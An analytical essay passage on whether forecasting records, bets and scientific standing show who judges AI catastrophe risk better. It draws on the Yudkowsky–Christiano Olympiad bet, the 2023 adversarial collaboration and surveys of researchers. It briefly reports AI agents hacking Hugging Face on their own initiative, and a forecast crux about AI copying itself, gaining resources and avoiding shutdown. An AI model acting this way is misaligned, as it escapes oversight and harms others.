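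Cotra named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. If her probabilities were accurate, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. In August she reviewed the progress so far in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, and she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

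Some results were hard to call even with clear wording. Cotra had given a 20% chance to AI writing a publishable paper in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. AI then proved more than a dozen open results, but several people doubted that it could write the papers, so she called the prediction ambiguous. The two AI models she used to help with scoring gave different answers on whether AI could already organise a child's birthday party. Scoring in August also favours predictions of fast progress, because a prediction that something will happen by December can already have come true but can't yet have failed.

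### The sceptics' records

Audits of sceptics are fewer and harder to interpret. An analyst who publishes as davegoldblatt (2026) extracted 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Gary Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT then scored the claims against evidence up to March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong, and his most accurate claims were specific technical criticisms of AI systems.

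This is far more complete than Garfinkel's six examples, and it should stop anyone from treating Marcus as always wrong. But it starts two months after the essay containing his most famous prediction, that deep learning was hitting a wall, so it leaves that essay out. It has nearly five claims per post, so many probably repeat each other. If he wrote in 50 posts that language models make things up, he could be credited with 50 correct claims for one insight. The claims also include descriptions of current systems and companies, which are easier to get right than forecasts. The summary score has no baseline.

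Marcus also makes annual predictions, and he counted all seven of his predictions for 2024 as correct. One was that there would be no massive advance, meaning either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. Anyone can check whether a company has released GPT-5, but people will disagree about whether it is disappointing. He was more precise about 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects many people's forecasts, quotes him predicting that no single system would solve more than four tasks from a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. He added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were solved, but he gave no probability, so nobody could give him extra credit for that.

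The same collection shows that bold forecasts of fast progress often fail too. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, a forecast the compiler judged mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and none did.

The economist Bryan Caplan bets on his beliefs, which at least forces him to be specific. In *AI Bet!*, he reports that ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics exam. He reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and that AI was unlikely to be an exception. He then bet against Barnett on how an AI would do on six of Caplan's exams by January 2029. GPT-4 soon got an A on a retake. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan describes giving it a new exam in case it had already seen the old one, and it got the highest mark in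 the class. Traders on Manifold later put his chance of winning the bet at 7%.

If Caplan loses, it will be evidence against his judgement about AI, but not very strong evidence, because a 95% base rate allows for one exception in twenty. His willingness to publish the result counts in his favour, particularly as he marked the exam himself. Barnett expected to lose one bet to people who thought AI would progress faster than he did, and he seems likely to win another against Caplan, who thought it would progress more slowly. The outcomes are some evidence of how well each man judged the pace of progress, but neither bet was about catastrophe.

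There seems to be no systematic audit of Hanson's predictions. Later developments fit his view of computing power and data better than Yudkowsky's, but Garfinkel points out that in the same debate Hanson praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing down facts and rules by hand. Cyc now looks like a dead end. Two predictions from a single debate, one right and one apparently wrong, are not enough to rate anyone.

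Larger bets are under way, but most will take years to settle. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms of Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in some year is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years would take average growth of about 7.2% a year. Karnofsky should accept these terms if he thinks the chance of either outcome is above one in six, and Caplan should accept if he thinks it is below. Caplan, who has money at stake, decides whether the condition has been met. Because Karnofsky wins if there is either a boom or a collapse, his winning might not show whether AI had turned out to be dangerous.

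In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The terms, in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), give MacAskill's side the money if US output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The break-even probability is

60,000 ÷ (60,000 + 240,000) = 20%

Someone at 25% and someone at 15% could both be happy with this bet, so taking it doesn't show a very large disagreement. MacAskill's side could win in any year before the deadline, while Moll's side can win only at the deadline. If many such bets are running, nearly all of those settled by 2030 will be wins for fast growth, even if most of the others later go the other way. Anyone who counts only settled bets will therefore underrate the sceptics.

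### The Olympiad disagreement

Only one of these disagreements had a probability from each person, a deadline and a result. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, discussed whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

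Christiano also worked out beforehand how much credit each of them would deserve. If AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 16 ÷ 8 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. If it didn't, the ratio would be 92 ÷ 84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Yudkowsky had more to gain because both of them thought gold was unlikely.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced systems that had each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano later confirmed that he had lost. If you had started with even odds on whether he or Yudkowsky was the better guide to such questions, a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise your probability for Yudkowsky to 67%.

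Several people in the discussion thought that change was too large. One said a ratio of 1.05 would be more reasonable, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano agreed it would be reasonable not to update much. He had no experience in automated theorem proving, and he thought the result would be weak evidence about their deeper disagreements over how AI develops.

The choice of problems also mattered. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With a slightly different set, both systems might have missed gold. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and the 2025 systems did not solve that year's. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that question,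 so the result does not show that Christiano forecast it better than he did.

Other people's forecasts provide a baseline. Soon after Christiano's post appeared, one commenter put the probability at 30%, and another said they had bet a new Manifold market on the question down from 58% to 40%. The table compares each forecast with Christiano's, and a ratio below 1 favours him.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Ratio against Christiano after a gold | Ratio if there had been no gold |
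|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 1 | 1 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2 | 0.91 |
| Commenter | 30% | 3.8 | 0.76 |
| Manifold market, after the trade | 40% | 5 | 0.65 |

The market beat Yudkowsky by a larger factor than Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Traders used play money and the market had just opened, so its accuracy may have been partly luck. But someone who cites this bet as proof of Yudkowsky's foresight should also mention that he thought gold was unlikely.

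Even here, Yudkowsky and Christiano had not fully settled the rules in advance. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that year's Olympiad. Traders on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about whether a newer model could qualify by solving old problems it had never seen. Christiano eventually clarified how he would judge the question and said he expected Yudkowsky to agree. The difference did not matter in the end, because the July results came from systems that existed in time.

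The bet can't favour either camp, because both men are in the camp that is concerned about AI risk. According to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano was predicting in November 2026 that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months.

The two men had also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time. Yudkowsky suggested several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

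## Does accuracy about AI progress carry over to judgement about catastrophe?

Accuracy about AI progress is probably only weak evidence of good judgement about catastrophe. People can be right about what AI systems will be able to do and wrong about whether those systems will destroy humanity. When researchers asked members of both camps about each question separately, the camps nearly agreed about capabilities, but their probabilities of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. Good forecasters may have general skills that help with both questions, but nobody has been able to check this on a question like extinction.

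### Powerful AI and what follows it

For AI to cause an existential catastrophe, someone has to build a sufficiently powerful system, and things then have to go very badly. If we ignore the chance that weaker AI could do it,

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe if there is powerful AI)

A forecaster's record of predicting test scores or the effects of scaling is mainly evidence of how well they can estimate the probability of powerful AI. Its relevance to a dispute about catastrophe depends on whether people disagree about that probability or about the probability that powerful AI, if built, would lead to catastrophe.

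The best evidence comes from an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which people who disagree try to work out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, define powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88%. Yet their final median estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.12% and 20%. Dividing each group's second figure by its first gives a rough value for the remaining term:

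sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%

The two groups disagree almost entirely about what happens once powerful AI exists. If the sceptics replaced their 90% probability that powerful AI will be developed with the concerned group's 88%, their estimate of catastrophe would still be about 0.12%. So neither group would have much reason to defer to the other about catastrophe, even if the other had a perfect record of predicting when powerful AI arrives.

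Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% because he thinks powerful AI has a 1% chance of arriving this century and a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. If AI keeps progressing faster than he predicted and he raises the chance of its arrival to 90%, his estimate of the risk rises to 9%. His record on AI progress is highly relevant, because his low estimate depended on slow progress. This example is only an illustration, since the medians may come from different people, and it doesn't apply to every sceptic.

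The two groups also disagreed about how far AI would go beyond the 95% threshold. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said this would never happen. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, as with self-driving cars, or thought that robots would lag well behind software. Evidence about AI progress can count against these views, so a prediction about robots may be more relevant than one about another exam.

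The camps also disagree about other predictions that have no clear bearing on the risk. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The median sceptic gave 2%, and every sceptic's estimate was below the lowest estimate in the concerned group. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control very capable AI, others as a sign that dangerous AI was close. If the growth comes, the concerned group will have been more accurate about the economy, but people will still disagree about what it means for the risk.

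### The 2023 collaboration

The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap can't be generalised to experts as a whole. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

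The participants spent eight weeks debating online and holding one-to-one video calls, most of which had a moderator. The sceptics also read a set of essays on AI risk and questioned outside specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

All this changed few minds. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after GPT-4's release.

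The definition of catastrophe covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. With a looser definition, the ratio between the two groups' estimates was smaller, but the estimates were still far apart. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The organisers listed several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a steep fall in human well-being. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of them in the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how soon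 the danger would arrive, and a record of predicting AI progress might be relevant to that part.

Tetlock et al. (2025) published a follow-up, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The original report's subtitle referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, while the article's refers to its "limits".

### How much a crux can settle

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that can be settled sooner than the disputed one and whose answers would change someone's view of it. Together with the organisers they came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. Participants estimated how likely the event in each question was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers could then calculate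 the participant's estimate for the case where the event did not happen, because the two cases, weighted by how likely each is, must average to the participant's current estimate.

A good crux has a real chance of happening and would substantially change someone's estimate. An event that would make you ten times as worried is a poor crux if you are almost certain it won't happen. To find shared cruxes, the organisers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and calculated how much they could expect each answer to narrow the gap between the two.

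The best shared crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a typical pair called Blake and Yael.

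| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. Averaging the logarithms of their odds gives about 22%, so the expected gap is

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

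The expected disagreement between Blake and Yael is about 5% smaller than before. (The published figure is 5.35%, because the researchers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale.) If evaluators find the abilities, the two will be further apart than when they started. The expected narrowing comes from the more likely case, in which evaluators don't find the abilities and Yael becomes less worried.

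Yael herself had no reason to expect the gap to narrow. Using her own 31.5%, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2, which is 22.7 again. It stays the same because if she expected the answer to lower her estimate on average, she should have lowered it already. Similarly, sceptics at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher. The 5% figure therefore partly follows from arithmetic, and a surprising result could matter much more. If evaluators found the abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%.

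The organisers also didn't ask what participants would think if several alarming things happened together. The answers they did collect were not very stable. One question was about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. The concerned participants' median estimate of catastrophe after such events was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour. The lower figure implies that the disasters would reduce their estimate of catastrophe. With only 22 participants, the study also can't reliably rank most of the cruxes against each other.

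### What has happened since

The METR question stays open until the end of 2030. METR has reported that AI can complete much longer tasks than in 2023 and is speeding up research at Anthropic, but it doesn't appear to have announced that any model has all three abilities. Nearly half the period has passed, so if the finding had been equally likely at any time, Yael's probability for it should have fallen from 31.5% to about 18%, and her estimate of catastrophe from 22.9% to about 21.4%. She could reasonably lower them by less, because models are far more capable now, which makes the finding more likely in the remaining years than in the early ones.

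The question's wording may cause a dispute before then. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether a system could avoid shutdown just by running several copies of itself, so that others take over when someone stops one, or would have to break into secure private computing clusters. The reader thought the second would take a team of human engineers. If an evaluator announced the first kind of success in 2028, the two camps might disagree about whether it settled the question.

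The table gives median forecasts for this question and some others from the project.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves one of several famous open maths problems | 10% | 20% |
| AI with general robotic skills assembles a detailed model car | 20% | 5% |
| Developers disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% |
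| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% |

The answer to the maths question is probably already yes, because the list included Navier–Stokes, but the rules still require a panel to agree that AI supplied the key pieces. If it does, the result favours the median sceptic over the median concerned participant by 2 to 1, although nobody spent more than ten minutes on the question.

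This was a remarkable advance in AI, but the participants' own estimates imply that it should hardly affect their views on catastrophe. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' figures were 0.12% and 0.10%. Someone who predicted the advance deserves credit for understanding AI, but neither group thought in 2023 that it would be much evidence about the danger.

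### Forecasting 25 years ahead

Even a record on more relevant questions would cover only a few years, while the dispute is about the rest of the century. In one large competition involving superforecasters, the average question was open for 214 days. The period from the 2023 collaboration to 2100 is about 130 times as long.

There is little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts over such periods. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, most arguments on the subject are anecdotal, with optimists listing old forecasts that look prescient and pessimists listing ones that failed badly. A proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce a result. Old forecasts are a poor substitute because many are too vague to score or concern things that nobody measures reliably any more.

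*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored some forecasts after 25 years. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

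Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no short-run advantage. This is the most direct evidence that short-run accuracy helps predict long-run accuracy. If people who know a subject can predict its next few years better than outsiders, the subject probably has some lasting regularities, and their knowledge may remain useful for longer. AI progress may be such a subject, since AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to several advances that later happened.

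But the study compared subjects and groups, so it doesn't show that the individuals who were most accurate after five years were still the most accurate after 25. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses, including small samples, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule. They also chose events that were neither very rare nor very common, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years. Existential catastrophe has never happened, so it falls well outside that range.

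They then checked how much the results depended on luck by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A single rare event would have changed who looked like the better forecaster, and the same is true of a forecasting record from years without a catastrophe.

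Tetlock also recorded whether forecasters thought nuclear deterrence was fragile or robust. The researchers expected this to affect people's forecasts, but they did not expect either view to go with greater accuracy in general. Which side did better would depend on whether deterrence really was fragile. The AI camps are in much the same position, because two people can be equally careful and good with probabilities, yet one can be badly wrong about catastrophe because she started from the wrong theory of how advanced AI behaves.

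### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check yet

Reciprocal scoring is one way to reward good forecasts without waiting for the outcome. The organisers of the 2022 tournament used it for questions about the distant future. Forecasters earn more the closer they come to predicting another group's median answer, while that group tries to predict theirs. If you believe the others are competent and looking for the truth, your best guess at their answer should be close to your best guess at the truth. The method also gives people a reason to think carefully about a question that won't be settled in their lifetime.

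Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another group's median has a weakness, because it rewards agreement even on a mistake. Suppose a forecaster finds a good new argument that the risk is 20%, but she can't share it and expects the other group's median to be 0.4%. She will earn the most by writing 0.4%. If everyone expects everyone else to write 0.4%, they can all earn their rewards by writing it too, whatever the true risk is.

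Reciprocal scoring is even less useful for deciding who counts as a peer, because someone has to choose the group whose median is used for scoring, and that means deciding in advance whose judgement to trust. A participant in the 2022 tournament who put AI-caused extinction at 3% would score well against the AI experts' median but badly against the superforecasters' median, which was far lower.

Among the 2023 participants, the most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. For the concerned group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether well-known alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. That would not have changed the median sceptic's view, so the answer to this question was more likely to widen the gap between the groups than to narrow it.

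Tetlock and colleagues propose reputational bets instead. Rival schools would agree in advance how much each outcome should raise or lower their standing, and a public scorecard would make it embarrassing to back out. Christiano and Yudkowsky did something similar when they worked out beforehand how much weight to give an AI winning an Olympiad gold. Reputational bets avoid rewarding conformity, but both sides have to find an event that they agree is relevant and whose outcome will be known soon.

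*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of finding such events by asking experts to draw up simplified networks of questions, in which the answer to one changes the probabilities of the others. A chain of these questions could connect an event next year to a catastrophe decades later. Forecasters can be scored on the early links as they are settled, but the last link, from dangerous AI to catastrophe, remains a matter of opinion.

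### How much skill might carry over

The best argument for transfer is that some forecasting skills don't belong to any one subject. A well-calibrated person, whose 20% predictions come true about 20% of the time, has learned not to exaggerate. Someone who changes his mind when AI surprises him is more likely to respond to evidence of danger, or to its absence, than someone who explains every surprise away. People who combine probabilities correctly also avoid errors that both camps would recognise. If powerful AI carried a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year, the risk over 50 years would be

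1 − (1 − 0.005)^50 ≈ 22%

Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how quickly risks add up over the years. Someone who put the risk at 0.5% a year and also at 0.5% over several years would be making a mistake, whatever the true danger of AI.

These skills help people avoid bad reasoning, but they aren't enough to produce the 0.5% estimate. Calibration is also much harder to check for very small probabilities. Suppose a sceptic often says 0.1%, and you want to know whether the events he gives that probability actually happen 1% of the time. It would take about 300 independent events, none of which happened, for the evidence to favour 0.1% over 1% by 15 to 1. Nobody has a record like that on anything resembling an AI catastrophe. A good record on questions where the answer is usually between 10% and 90% doesn't show that a person can tell 0.1% from 1%, or from 20%.

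Methods that work for short-run forecasts may also be the wrong ones for judging catastrophic risk. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration relied on the rule that the world usually changes slowly, which works well for most questions that resolve within two years. The concerned participants thought AI would be too unusual for that rule, and relied more on multi-step theoretical arguments. Each group knew that its own approach sometimes fails. Scores on ordinary questions can't show which approach is better for an event without precedent. The 2022 tournament found that accuracy was unrelated to views on risk, but this doesn't show whether skill carries over, since it could carry over completely and still be equally common in both camps.

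The Forecasting Research Institute considers it an open question how much accuracy about 2030 should increase our trust in someone's estimate for 2100. For records on AI progress alone, a small increase seems reasonable. If the person with the better record is the better forecaster of AI progress 80% of the time, and that skill has a one in five chance of carrying over to catastrophe (a guess), then that person is the better judge of catastrophe 56% of the time (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50%), a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

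Track records on how AI systems misbehave and how institutions respond should count for more, because they bear on what happens after powerful AI arrives. The 2023 forecasts will provide some by 2030. If evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown, the result will favour the median concerned participant over the median sceptic by 25 to 1. If they don't, it will favour the sceptic by 99 to 75, or about 1.3 to 1. The median sceptic said finding these abilities would raise his estimate of catastrophe to 1%, but he may have been thinking only of the danger they would reveal. He would also have learned that people he disagreed with had understood these systems better than he had, which is a separate reason to move towards their view.

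## Do publications and scientific standing identify the better judge?

Scientists at the top of the field are in both camps. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, but Hinton and Bengio think AI could destroy humanity and LeCun does not. Ordinary published researchers disagree just as widely. The few studies that compare eminence with forecasting accuracy find little or no connection, although none concerns AI catastrophe.

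### What a publication record measures

A paper at a good conference shows that a few reviewers found its methods sound and its results new. A citation shows that a later author used the paper or thought it worth mentioning, perhaps to criticise it. Neither requires the author to have predicted anything about society. If a machine learning researcher claims that a training method works, other laboratories may try it within weeks, and a mistake will hurt her reputation. If she tells an interviewer that AI will never threaten anyone, no reviewer checks the remark, and her publication record stays the same whether or not she is right.

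Citation totals also grow with the number of people in a field. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* describes Bengio as the most cited scientist alive. His total reflects both the quality of his work and the number of people who now build on deep learning, the neural network methods behind current AI, so an equally good scientist in a small field could not reach it.

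The Turing Award is more informative in one respect, because all three winners kept working on neural networks through years when most of their colleagues had given up on them, and they turned out to be right. That was foresight about AI, much like early belief in scaling, but all three showed it, so it doesn't help identify the better judge among them. Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics was also for work on neural networks, so it adds little to the comparison.

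### The Turing laureates

Hinton has put the chance of disaster at 10% to 20%. In November 2026 Bengio warned that "we're racing towards huge dangers". Forlini notes that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative in July 2026, LeCun blamed the developers for testing them in badly designed, leaky enclosures and said such incidents were totally preventable.

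In Seoul that October, LeCun also called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's systems are not clever enough to control humanity, according to the Korean reporter 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He thinks that outside mathematics and software, they mostly reproduce what people already know. He expects AI to improve gradually across many fields, so that no system able to dominate everyone would suddenly appear.

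One could treat the laureates as a panel that voted two to one for concern. Suppose each of them has a 60% chance of being on the right side, independently of the others. Each vote then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and LeCun's vote cancels one of the other two:

1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1.5

The true figure is probably lower, because Hinton and Bengio have known each other's work for decades and did not reach their views in isolation. Hinton also had the Turing Award both before and after he changed his mind. Until about 2023, he thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He reasonably changed his mind when the systems improved faster than he expected, but anyone who had deferred to him because of the prize would have had to change their mind too.

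### Surveys of published researchers

The newest survey suggests that worry is now common in the profession. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. But this policy preference doesn't show that they think catastrophe is likely, since someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% may consider that a good reason to slow down.

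The largest survey is from University College London. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. They wanted to know whether a public debate full of extreme promises and threats represented researchers' views. Only 4% of the people they invited took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends a rival survey.

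That rival survey, from October 2023, is still the usual source for researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses (15%). Each respondent saw one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

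| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%. You can therefore infer very little about someone's views on AI risk from the fact that they publish at these venues.

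The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its median estimate was twice as high in both 2022 and 2023. Different people answered each question, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but a group with settled views would not have produced this pattern. Small changes of wording can affect the public's estimates even more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked.

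Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of how the 2023 survey framed its questions and of its funding from Open Philanthropy. A more basic worry is that people who fear AI may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines also had a median of 5%, so committed safety advocates cannot have produced that figure. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues add in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most demographic groups responded at similar rates. The 85% who did not respond may still have differed from those who did, but this evidence makes a large distortion of the median less likely.

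Some surveys produce more alarming numbers because they use a lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged that 18 had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But a financial loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and someone who firmly doubts that AI will cause extinction could still easily expect a loss that large.

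In one forecast from the 2023 survey, respondents estimated when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 27 years. OpenAI announced its solution to Navier–Stokes, one of these problems, after three years, although mathematicians worked on it alongside the AI models. Publishing in the field did not give most respondents a good sense of how soon this would happen.

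### Citations, seniority and subfield

Surveys provide only a little evidence on whether the best scientists are less worried about AI than the average conference author. Grace and colleagues found that neither citation counts nor years in the field had a significant effect on forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task, but they did not publish the same comparison for extinction. The median extinction estimate was 5% in both universities and industry. It was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. People who had thought a lot about the subject had a median of 9%, but they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

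*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an older survey, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, that compares highly cited researchers with others. One of its four groups came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI, of whom 29 replied. On average, these 29 gave an 8% chance that human-level AI, if it ever existed, would turn out extremely badly for humanity. The average over all 170 respondents was 18%.

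The other groups suggest that something other than eminence explains this calm. Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, who were published researchers but mostly not famous, gave only 6%. People at conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 24%, which pulled the overall average up. The answers seem to have depended on whether people had chosen to work on general intelligence, not on how often others had cited them. Even this is tentative, because two of the groups had only 29 and 26 people.

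A researcher's subfield probably still makes the largest difference to their view of the risk. A February 2026 poll of 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk found a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Many of them entered the field because they thought the risk was high, so the figure can't show that studying the subject makes people worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also links concern to familiarity with safety research.

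### Eminence and accuracy

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known study of whether distinguished people forecast well. Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and by 2003 he had collected 82,361 probability estimates from them. They typically estimated how likely something was to stay the same, increase or decrease. The experts did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. A doctorate or many years of experience made almost no difference to accuracy, and the experts journalists consulted most tended to be more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues.

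Accuracy was more closely related to how people thought. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who combined several and doubted all of them. This is hard to apply to AI risk without circularity, since each camp can accuse the other of relying on one big idea. Tetlock's famous experts were prominent in the media, which is different from having high standing among scientists.

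DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested whether academics with higher standing make more accurate predictions. Thousands of people recruited online had pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes, with various payments and other incentives. DellaVigna and Pope then asked 208 academic experts to predict how many points people would score in 15 versions of the task. Citations, academic rank, field and experience with similar experiments did not correlate with accuracy. The experts made smaller errors than students and other non-experts, but were no better at ranking the 15 versions from least to most effective. The researchers could also use non-experts' effort, confidence and success on some of the predictions to pick out non-experts who beat the experts on the rest.

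In a follow-up, DellaVigna and Pope changed the participants or the task and got similar results each time. They also asked experts to predict the effects of these changes, and Chicago Booth reported on the predictions under the headline *why experts are often bad predicting test results*.

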